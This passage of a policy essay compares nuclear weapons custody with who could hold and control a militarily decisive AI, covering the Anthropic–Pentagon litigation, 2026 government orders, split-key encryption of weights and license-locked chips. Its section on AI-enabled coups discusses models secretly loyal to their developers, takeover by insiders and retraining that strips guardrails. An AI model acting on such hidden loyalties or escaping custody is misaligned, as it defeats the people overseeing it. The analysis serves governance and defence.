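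A contractual ban is much weaker than a veto, because Anthropic could not see or stop a violation. But if Michael described the meeting accurately, Anthropic's authority over those two uses would have been something like the president's over nuclear weapons, since officers could not lawfully have gone ahead without the company's consent.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company whose technology is built into military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations." This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which the district court agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

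### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
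| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Anthropic's free speech claim | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The courts also drew different conclusions from the same technology. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The district court concluded that the only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was "trust".

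The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber." Both courts had a point, since a maker cannot control a copy once it is in place, but a customer who wants a better one has to accept whatever the maker has trained into it.

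Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The more serious consequence for custody is that, if the ruling stands, a company can keep its weights and still have little power to limit how the military uses them.

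In the latest ruling in the dispute, the D.C. Circuit left the designation under the 2018 law in force. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

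On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

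The Pentagon started moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that 90 percent of that work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to follow by October and that the Pentagon was starting to use other advanced models adapted for the military. Giving up Claude freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's terms, but it still depended on private companies for its models.

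Even the boycott had gaps. In April, according to news reports that the district court cited, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

### Early access under the June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for the government to examine advanced models before their release. He had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the final version as scaled back.

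*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A participating company would let the government use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the company gave it to other "trusted partners," which the company and the government would choose together. The order explicitly does not authorize any licensing requirement.

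Civilian departments share the work, but the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centers, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, as assessors. Those centers depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be a better check on the NSA's technical work than on the military's influence.

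Two days after the order, Michael said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Mythos. But he did not welcome the idea of the government taking over the models. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Michael said it was the companies' responsibility to be careful.

### Commerce takes two models out of use

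The Commerce Department went much further ten days after the order. On 12 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to a scramble over the previous 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the secretary of the treasury. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding before the government acted.

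The department applied a veto on release to models that were already on sale. The veto's legal basis was doubtful. The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. According to an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June.

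Fable 5 became available again before any court could settle the question. Rasser dates its return to 30 June, after 18 days, while Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says both models returned on 1 July. A civilian department had stopped worldwide use of two of the country's most capable models without taking possession of their weights. It did this by letter, which worked because the company holding the weights chose to obey.

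Rasser calls such orders "blunt tools" and wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of advanced models and have legal power to impose emergency measures that fit the problem. The agency would judge evidence like Amazon's by a standard process instead of taking one company's word against another's. Rasser does not propose that the agency hold the models.

The June shutdown also makes the framework seem less voluntary. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that refuses early access has to consider that the Commerce Department might later act against its model. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not see what companies had agreed to.

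### The NSA and the White House

The NSA's role grew during the year. It judged which models the June order covered, and *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that it also help companies detect threats to the data centers where they keep their weights. Companies would take part voluntarily and keep possession of their models, but the NSA would help guard them, much as soldiers guarded bombs that legally belonged to the AEC.

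In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

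In this December request, the NSA sought a new form of control over use. It wanted to limit what companies did with their own models, before any customer was involved, whereas the Pentagon in February had wanted to use a company's model without the company's limits. The NSA made only a request, and the public knows of it through a newspaper report, so it is weak evidence of how far the agency could go if a company refused.

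Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October. The *Washington Examiner* reported its name as the "Super Intelligence Force." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The task force can coordinate what agencies do, but it cannot take a company's model weights or block a release without other legal authority. The choice of Clayton matters more for now because it put an intelligence official in charge instead of the secretary of defense or energy.

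Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that White House officials and the companies were working on safety measures out of public view, and that lawmakers had criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. These talks are not covered by any law like the one that required the AEC to keep Congress informed.

### The Energy Department

The AEC's weapons work eventually passed to the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration now oversees the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The department would be an obvious candidate if Congress wanted a civilian agency with experience of guarding dangerous secrets, but the June order does not name it.

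The Energy Department's laboratories have obtained advanced models by agreement with the companies. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Because the model would run on a government machine, the arrangement came closer to government possession than anything the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic.

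The department has also helped companies make their models safer. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes joint work with the National Nuclear Security Administration to stop people using AI models to help build nuclear weapons. After Trump's order of 27 February 2026, the same agency told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. The district court later found that the Energy Department and other agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out the president's ban.

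In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, called the Genesis Mission. The department could use it to build its own scientific models, but the order gave it no claim on AI companies' best models.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to put their systems through an Energy Department testing program before releasing them, and to hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

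The bill therefore combines access with a veto on release. It would let the department obtain copies of the weights for testing, but would not make it the sole holder. It would also have officials draw up options for preventing or managing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it mentions nationalization as one option. None of these measures comes closer than that to the outright transfer in the 1946 act.

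## Could custody of an AI be split or locked?

Nuclear states have divided control of a weapon by storing its parts separately and by fitting coded locks. Engineers could imitate both with AI, by encrypting a model's weights and giving someone else the key, or by building chips that run only with a valid license. But encryption protects the weights only until someone decrypts them to run the model. Anyone who copies them at that point no longer needs the key holder. A sealed chip could prevent this copying, but the strongest versions exist only as designs.

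### What could be divided

To use a model, someone needs the weights, enough compute, a way to give it instructions and, if the weights are encrypted, the decryption key. A different organization could hold each of these.

Companies already give users the right to instruct a model without giving them its weights. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, explains that outsiders can reach a closed model only through a controlled interface, such as a chat product. But the company still holds the weights, the key and usually the compute.

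Encryption scrambles an AI's weights so that they are useless without a key, a number short enough to fit on a small device. A security guide from RAND recommends encrypting weights and limiting access to staff whose roles require it. Companies do this to prevent theft, and normally keep the key themselves. A company could divide control further by giving the key to another organization, but custody would be split only if the company kept no copy.

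Several people could also share the key. In the simplest method, one person gets a random number as long as the key, and another gets the result of combining that number with the key. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, but the two together recover it. More elaborate methods can produce five shares, any three of which recover the key. That would partly answer General Lemnitzer's 1962 objection to coded locks, because losing one headquarters would not make the system unusable.

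Controlling compute separately is a weaker barrier. Someone with the weights and the key still needs suitable chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and many companies rent them out.

### Why a copy ends the division

An officer who stole the drawings for a nuclear capsule in 1950 would still have needed plutonium, which came from the AEC's reactors. Someone copying an AI model's weights needs only access to the file and space to store it.

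An encrypted copy of a model can't be run without the key, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Unless the hardware prevents it, whoever controls those machines can save the decrypted weights and run them later on other machines. The AEC could withhold a capsule again once the armed forces returned it after a training exercise, but an agency that has released a key can't undo the copying. The parties to a divided AI might therefore have to cooperate only once, whereas India's agencies would have to bring the parts together for every warhead.

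The company that trained the model had the decrypted weights before anyone else held a key. It would have to delete every other copy, and an inspector could not prove that it had. The speaker in *Security*, a talk posted by the research group FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer. The company's staff might also be able to train a similar model. According to RAND's report on protecting AI research, know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people. Splitting custody would therefore restrain the company less than it restrained the AEC or the armed forces in 1950.

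Even one custodian would struggle to keep the weights secure. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), another RAND report, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's summary of the same title. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report defines five levels of security, and at the highest a developer could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls for reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which developers have to plan years ahead.

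### Chips that need a license

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposes a counterpart for AI chips to the permissive action links (PALs) used on nuclear weapons. A chip would work only with a license key that its maker or a regulator renewed periodically. Some commercial products already use such licenses.

Knight (2024) reported in *Wired* that a national or international regulator could cut off a user by refusing to renew a chip's license. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, suggested that a chip might also block the deployment of a model that had not passed a safety test.

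An expiring license is easier to revoke than a decryption key, because it lapses unless the issuer renews it. But it controls the chip rather than the model. A licensed owner could run a stolen model on the chip unless the chip also checks what it is running. The many chips already sold without such locks would also keep working.

A more ambitious proposal would control the model as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, a tamper-proof box would enclose each powerful chip and a small supervising processor. The processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, and could limit how much computing the chip did. Developers could also encrypt a model's weights so that only particular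 sealed chips could decrypt them, which would let the data center's owner run the model without being able to copy it.

Parts of this technology are in use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites related security hardware in iPhones, Google's data centers and defense products. The full design is still conceptual. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, checking a chip's location could start with little delay, while other mechanisms might need years of research.

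These locks share some weaknesses. A chip's owner may have years to try to open it, and a flaw in the supervising software could affect every chip that uses it. Someone who stole the secret used to issue licenses could issue their own. Failure is also worse than with a bomb, because a thief who gets decrypted weights out of one sealed chip can make as many copies as they like, whereas defeating a PAL yields only one weapon.

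### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is much more modest. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, which might include periodic location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by Laiba Rehman (2026), quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require mechanisms that could detect illegal diversion of exported chips. The department could accept periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that the audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could hide the evidence.

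The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it announced on 30 November that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

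On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The act would help the government locate exported chips. Accounting was the first duty on the Military Liaison Committee's list in 1948, so locating chips is part of custody. But the act would not lock the chips or divide control of a model running in the United States.

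### A company, an agency and a president

Suppose a company builds a model for war and never sells it to the public. The company stores the encrypted weights in its own data center. A civilian agency holds the only decryption key, and the armed forces may use the model only after a presidential order. The table shows what each party could do alone while the stored weights are still encrypted.

| Party | Could do alone | Could not do alone |
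|---|---|---|
| Company | Block use by refusing to run the model or by deleting the file | Run the model, unless it had secretly kept an unencrypted copy |
| Civilian agency | Block use by withholding or losing the key | Run the model, because it has neither the weights nor the compute |
| President | Forbid military use, or order the agency to release the key | Decrypt or run the model personally |
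| Armed forces | Prepare to use the model | Obtain the file or the key |

The company and the agency could run the model together without the president. The law would forbid military use, but nothing in the equipment would prevent it. To make the president's consent physically necessary, the agency could hold one share of the key and the White House another.

Suppose the president lawfully orders the model's use in a single campaign, and the agency sends the key to the company's data center. The company would then have the weights, the key and the compute, so it could keep running the model after the campaign ended and ignore any later orders. If the model ran in a military data center instead, the armed forces could do the same.

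Sealed chips could prevent this if the agency sent the key only to the chips, with a license that expired after a set time. But the chips' maker, and anyone who could change their supervising software, might then be able to remove the lock, which would make them custodians too, even if the law did not recognize them as such.

The agency would face the always/never dilemma again when it chose how long each license lasted. A one-day license would give it close control, but an enemy who cut communications could leave the armed forces without the model by the next morning. They wouldn't face that risk with a one-year license, but it would restrain them very little during a war.

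The division would be weakest against the president. A president who could dismiss the head of the agency would in effect control the key as well as the order. Only the company could then refuse, and the government can pressure a company.

### Seizing power from within

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are concerned with this kind of insider in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A coup has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, but AI systems that replaced them could obey one person. The argument assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

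A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to the developer's own leaders, a problem that the custody of bombs never raised. Such a model would still serve those leaders even if the armed forces held the weights, a civilian agency held the key, and every lock worked. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. Checking the weights against it later would reveal any tampering, but not a loyalty instilled during training. They therefore also want different teams to handle different stages of training, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces to buy from several independent developers.

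Davidson and colleagues also worry about versions of a model without guardrails, the restrictions that make it refuse harmful requests. A company could require several people to approve access to such a version, or avoid making one. Joint approval needs no new chips, but it has to constrain senior executives, who might be able to pressure the other approvers. Researchers also routinely retrain models, which can remove the guardrails. Davidson and colleagues say preventing this needs more research.

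Under one proposal for autonomous weapons, several officials would have to approve orders to large groups of weapons, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, different officers could each command a small group. Either arrangement would restrain a president more than the American system for nuclear weapons does, though waiting for a court could be too slow in a battle.

Someone may not need custody of autonomous weapons to control them. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos, stresses that a person with exclusive access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos might use it to take over such weapons, a danger Davidson and colleagues also describe. Rules about who may command the weapons would not stop that person.

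Davidson and colleagues are especially hopeful about contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous uses. They argue that a government cannot change the terms of such a contract by itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how limited that protection is, because the Pentagon blacklisted the company instead. Davidson and colleagues had in mind terms enforced by the technology itself, and Anthropic's were not. Such terms would have been harder to break, but the Pentagon could still have changed suppliers, so a company's veto is much more effective if its competitors insist on the same one.

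They advise against putting all advanced AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government did so, they would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalization, and they would want courts and the legislature to oversee the project. They would also let several organizations sell access to the models. By their standard, a civilian agency that held the only decisive AI, as the AEC held the bombs in 1947, would need all these checks.

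Auditors and legislators could use a model through a monitored interface without holding a copy. This would ease the apparent conflict between the advice to share AI more widely and the need to keep the weights in few hands. Whoever ran the interface could still cut off the auditors and legislators.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they hope that most people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This hope seems reasonable for an executive who happens to have access to an unrestricted model, but less so for a president who is already replacing the officials whose approval the safeguards require.

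## What does the nuclear record predict about who would hold a decisive AI?

Nuclear history suggests that the US government would claim authority over the use of a militarily decisive AI well before it took the model from the company that built it. For some years the company would probably keep the newest version while the armed forces held copies. A civilian agency might get legal custody if Congress nationalized the industry, but it would struggle to act as custodian without the company's engineers. These predictions rest on a few countries' experience with a very different technology.

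### The six duties of a custodian

In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined custody of the bomb as six duties. If the government treated an advanced AI model as a strategic weapon, somebody would have to perform each of them.

| Duty in 1948 | Equivalent for an AI | Who could do it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account for weapons and parts | Know where every copy of the weights is | The company for its own copies; the Pentagon and its contractors for theirs |
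| Protect them in storage | Guard the weights and the data centers | The company, perhaps with the NSA's help |
| Inspect them | Test what the model can do and how it behaves | The company; the NSA for hacking ability; independent testers such as METR |
| Repair them | Correct faults by retraining | The company |
| Provide them for military training | Let officers practice with the model | The armed forces, with a copy or a connection |
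| Provide them for scientific study | Let researchers examine the model | The company; national laboratories that have a copy |

The company appears in five of the six rows, and only it can do the repairs. Even when the Pentagon had its own copy of Claude, it needed Anthropic to train each new version.

The government can help most by protecting model weights from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. If so, China might already have copies of any weights a government agency took over now.

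Training could cause disputes too. In the late 1950s the AEC worried about an accidental nuclear explosion during military exercises and wanted the forces to practice with dummy weapons. The Joint Chiefs insisted on real ones. According to the paper sent with Belk's memorandum, President Eisenhower sided with the Joint Chiefs in November 1960, and the AEC got only a reporting procedure. Similarly, the custodian of an AI might offer officers a weaker model for exercises when they want the full one.

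In March 1951 Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, called his agency's custody an empty concept because soldiers were doing so much of the work. A new AI agency would start from a weaker position, because the AEC's laboratories had designed the bombs, while this agency would own a model it had not trained and did not know how to improve. It could hire people who did. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government project might draft many or even most of the leading companies' employees, but the agency would then be much like those companies under a new owner.

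Legal custody would still have some effect. A few weeks after Dean called it empty, Truman approved the transfer of nine complete bombs to the air force, which Dean described as the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for them. Until then the military had needed the president's order to take them, even though the AEC had few people at its storage sites. An AI agency could also require an order, but it might not notice if an engineer ran a copy without one.

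### Authority before possession

A government can claim authority over a weapon with one order, but taking custody requires staff, buildings and usually a law. Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan in a day in August 1945, but the Atomic Energy Commission did not take over the bombs until January 1947. A government that feared a company's AI would therefore probably restrict or direct its use before trying to take custody of it.

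The nuclear record is weak evidence about who would hold a decisive AI, because the army already had the bombs in 1945 and Truman was giving orders to his own officers. The events of 2026 are better evidence, because the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models out of use by sending a letter, without ever holding their weights.

But a government can control an AI that a company holds only if the company obeys and can keep the weights safe. A government that expected defiance or theft might seize the weights immediately. This prediction would be wrong if a government's first response to a frightening demonstration of AI was to take the weights.

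### The first legal holder

The first custodians of nuclear weapons were civilian in some countries and military in others. India and Israel started with civilian custody, Britain and Pakistan started with military control, and the US Army held the American bombs before the civilian Atomic Energy Commission did. The American case does suggest that if Congress took over the whole AI industry in peacetime, it would put a civilian agency in charge. In 1946 the bombs went to civilians along with the plants, patents and research, and AI has many more civilian uses than atomic energy had.

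Some writers want nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, describes two economists' May case for nationalizing parts of the industry, and replies that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. The American government has usually resisted them. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, which the government mostly buys rather than produces.

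The government could also get a decisive AI without nationalizing anything, by paying a company to build a model for war. The Defense Department could then own the model from the start, much as British officers arranged to hold their country's bombs before any existed. Such a contract would make a civilian agency less likely to be the first public holder, but it would not test the prediction about Congress, which would fail if Congress nationalized the industry in peacetime and put the Defense Department in charge.

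### Custody follows the people who do the work

The AEC lost most of its weapons partly because it accepted the military's standard for judging custody. In May 1952 Dean dismissed the Joint Chiefs' argument about the national interest as "an assertion unsupported by evidence," but he also wrote that, for atomic weapons, the national interest was a matter of readiness to attack when ordered. That left him little reason to refuse the Joint Chiefs any weapons they said they needed, and in the same memorandum he offered to help provide more. A custodian of AI that judged its own work by how quickly the armed forces could act would find it just as hard to refuse their requests.

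The soldiers who maintained the early bombs belonged to the services that would drop them. With AI, company engineers would maintain the system and military officers would use it. If an agency took legal custody without building its own technical staff, the engineers' employer would probably keep practical control of the newest version. Forces that had to work without a network connection would get copies.

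The strongest evidence against a general drift toward the user is that custody sometimes stays where it is and control sometimes tightens again. *Guarding the guardians* describes a resurgence of assertive control between 1959 and 1962, after several years of delegation. Russia's 12th Main Directorate and Israel's nuclear agency have both held weapons or their cores for others to use, but both had trained staff of their own, so they may be examples of the same rule. A clearer exception would be an AI agency that relied on outside engineers for nearly all the work but could still refuse demands from the engineers' employer or the military, and enforce the refusal.

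### Permission in advance

If commanders used a decisive AI in fighting that moved faster than officials could confer, political leaders would probably approve some actions in advance, as Eisenhower did for air defense in 1956. That year he also loosened custody to save time. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Department of Defense agreed that AEC custodians would automatically release their finished weapons in a defense emergency.

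The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects something similar in the companies that build AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he argues that fast-moving AI development, like a military campaign, can't be run by issuing regulations. He expects that the faster development moves, the more will depend on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

Better communications can reduce the need to delegate. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An hour would still be too long during a cyberattack that lasted minutes. Presidents can also withdraw advance permission, as Eisenhower did in 1960 when he ended the automatic release of the AEC's weapons.

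Leaders could also delegate the power to stop an AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, though more senior staff would have to approve keeping it halted. This is much safer than what Eisenhower delegated, because a mistaken halt wastes time and money, while a mistaken nuclear strike could start a war.

The prediction about speed would be wrong if a country used such an AI throughout a major cyber conflict and its leaders approved every attack individually. Outsiders might not find out for a long time, since Eisenhower's instructions took more than forty years to become public.

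### The president

American nuclear weapons passed from the army to the AEC and then to the armed forces, but the authority to use them stayed with the president. The president was the only person who could settle disputes between the AEC and the military, and the 1946 act let him move weapons from one to the other without asking Congress. If several agencies and a company were competing over a decisive AI, their disputes would go to the president too, and the president's power over it would probably grow no matter who held the weights.

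This pattern may owe more to the American system than to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union let its Politburo decide on nuclear use, and Israel reportedly requires two ministers to agree. If an AI were in constant use, the president might also keep only the gravest decisions, such as whether to use it against another country's nuclear forces.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president alone order a halt to training, but would require a board to approve major steps forward. If Congress required a second person's consent to use a decisive AI, and a president obeyed that law during a war, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

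### Companies under government direction

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of government control of AI. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He presented this mainly as a prediction, though he also thought it was the only sane option. By December 2026 the labs had not publicly merged, but the forecast extends through 2028.

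Aschenbrenner uses nuclear history mainly to predict when the government will act on AI. American officials were slow to take the bomb seriously. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 a government committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Once enough scientists and officials believed in the bomb, the government moved quickly, and Aschenbrenner expects the same with AI. This is plausible, but the bomb is an example that favors his argument. The government later tried to control the spread of cryptography and largely failed.

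He also argues that only the government can provide "a sane chain of command," because its institutions have lasted for centuries and already restrain its use of nuclear weapons. But nearly three years after Hiroshima, the secretary of the army still thought it wasn't settled who could order an atomic strike, and a decade later generals had secret permission to order one themselves.

The nuclear precedent also fits Aschenbrenner's forecast poorly on custody. He notes that private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, and he calls his main scenario "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. If companies do keep the AI's weights, the history of military aircraft may be a better guide than the history of nuclear weapons.

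The government might get much of this control without a merger. Officials could ask to follow each company's progress, and the companies would know that officials could use export-control law against them if they refused. No agency would need to own anything, and Congress might never vote on the arrangement.

Bostrom would rather see companies own AGI, with shareholders around the world and a government that sets the rules. He notes that a US government project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. He also thinks the US government can control a company without owning it. The government usually has no stake in defense contractors, but it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances and places its staff in their factories. AI companies may be more vulnerable to seizure than those contractors, since they could make enormous profits while employing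 few people.

Bostrom suggests spreading a company's data centers across several countries to make seizure harder. If the United States broke its promises to foreign investors, the host governments could, as a last resort, take the data centers on their soil. American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft alarmed members of Congress in 1960 for a similar reason. Bostrom sees the hosts' power as a safeguard, but a government that considered the AI decisive in war would want to bring the data centers home because of it.

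A company might also become too powerful for the government to direct. Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that armies may come to depend entirely on AI to protect them from other armies' AI, and that the leading company could gain unprecedented power. In June 2026 Cotra judged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be within a few months of each other. That closeness helps the government change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic.

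If one company were far ahead, the government would lose that option. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario of very rapid progress in which the first project to build AGI could choose whether to give the weights to political leaders. Nuclear history has no example of this, because no private company has ever had a finished bomb that the state lacked.

### A civilian board, or the armed forces

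Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government will or should centralize AGI development, but proposes that, if it does, Congress create a civilian-led board of technical experts. The board could block the training of larger models and certain uses of them within the project. It would not decide how to use AI against other countries. It would still have more power than the AEC, which ran the bomb factories but had little say in how many bombs they made.

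The Interim Committee of 1945 is one of the proposal's precedents, and Hastings-Woodhouse links it to a belief that atomic energy should not be under military control. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the committee worked on the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers fill the top posts.

The proposal also draws on two later bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding safety rules for civilian power plants. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees nuclear weapons plants, but the Energy Department must only respond to its recommendations and may reject them. Congress gave civilian experts binding power over reactors but not over weapons plants, so if it came to see AI as a weapon, it might create a board that could only advise.

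The armed forces would be most likely to hold a decisive AI alone if they had ordered it specifically for war and it needed little further improvement. A war might also persuade Congress to let them take over a commercial model. Otherwise a good copy would probably satisfy them.

### No single holder

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that any country could keep a decisive AI to itself. They reject a new Manhattan Project because satellites could easily spot the site and China would probably attack it before letting the United States gain permanent dominance. They expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

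Hendrycks and colleagues' nuclear examples give the theory mixed support. They recount that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large programs. A government might be more willing to sabotage a data center, since that would be easier and probably less bloody, but fear of a rival's weapon has not reliably led to an attack.

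The theory is about which countries would have a decisive AI, but it also has implications for who would have custody within a country. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers built far from cities and open to some outside scrutiny. A government that feared sabotage would be tempted to spread copies of its AI across many protected sites, as the Joint Chiefs did with the bombs. Many of those sites would probably be military.

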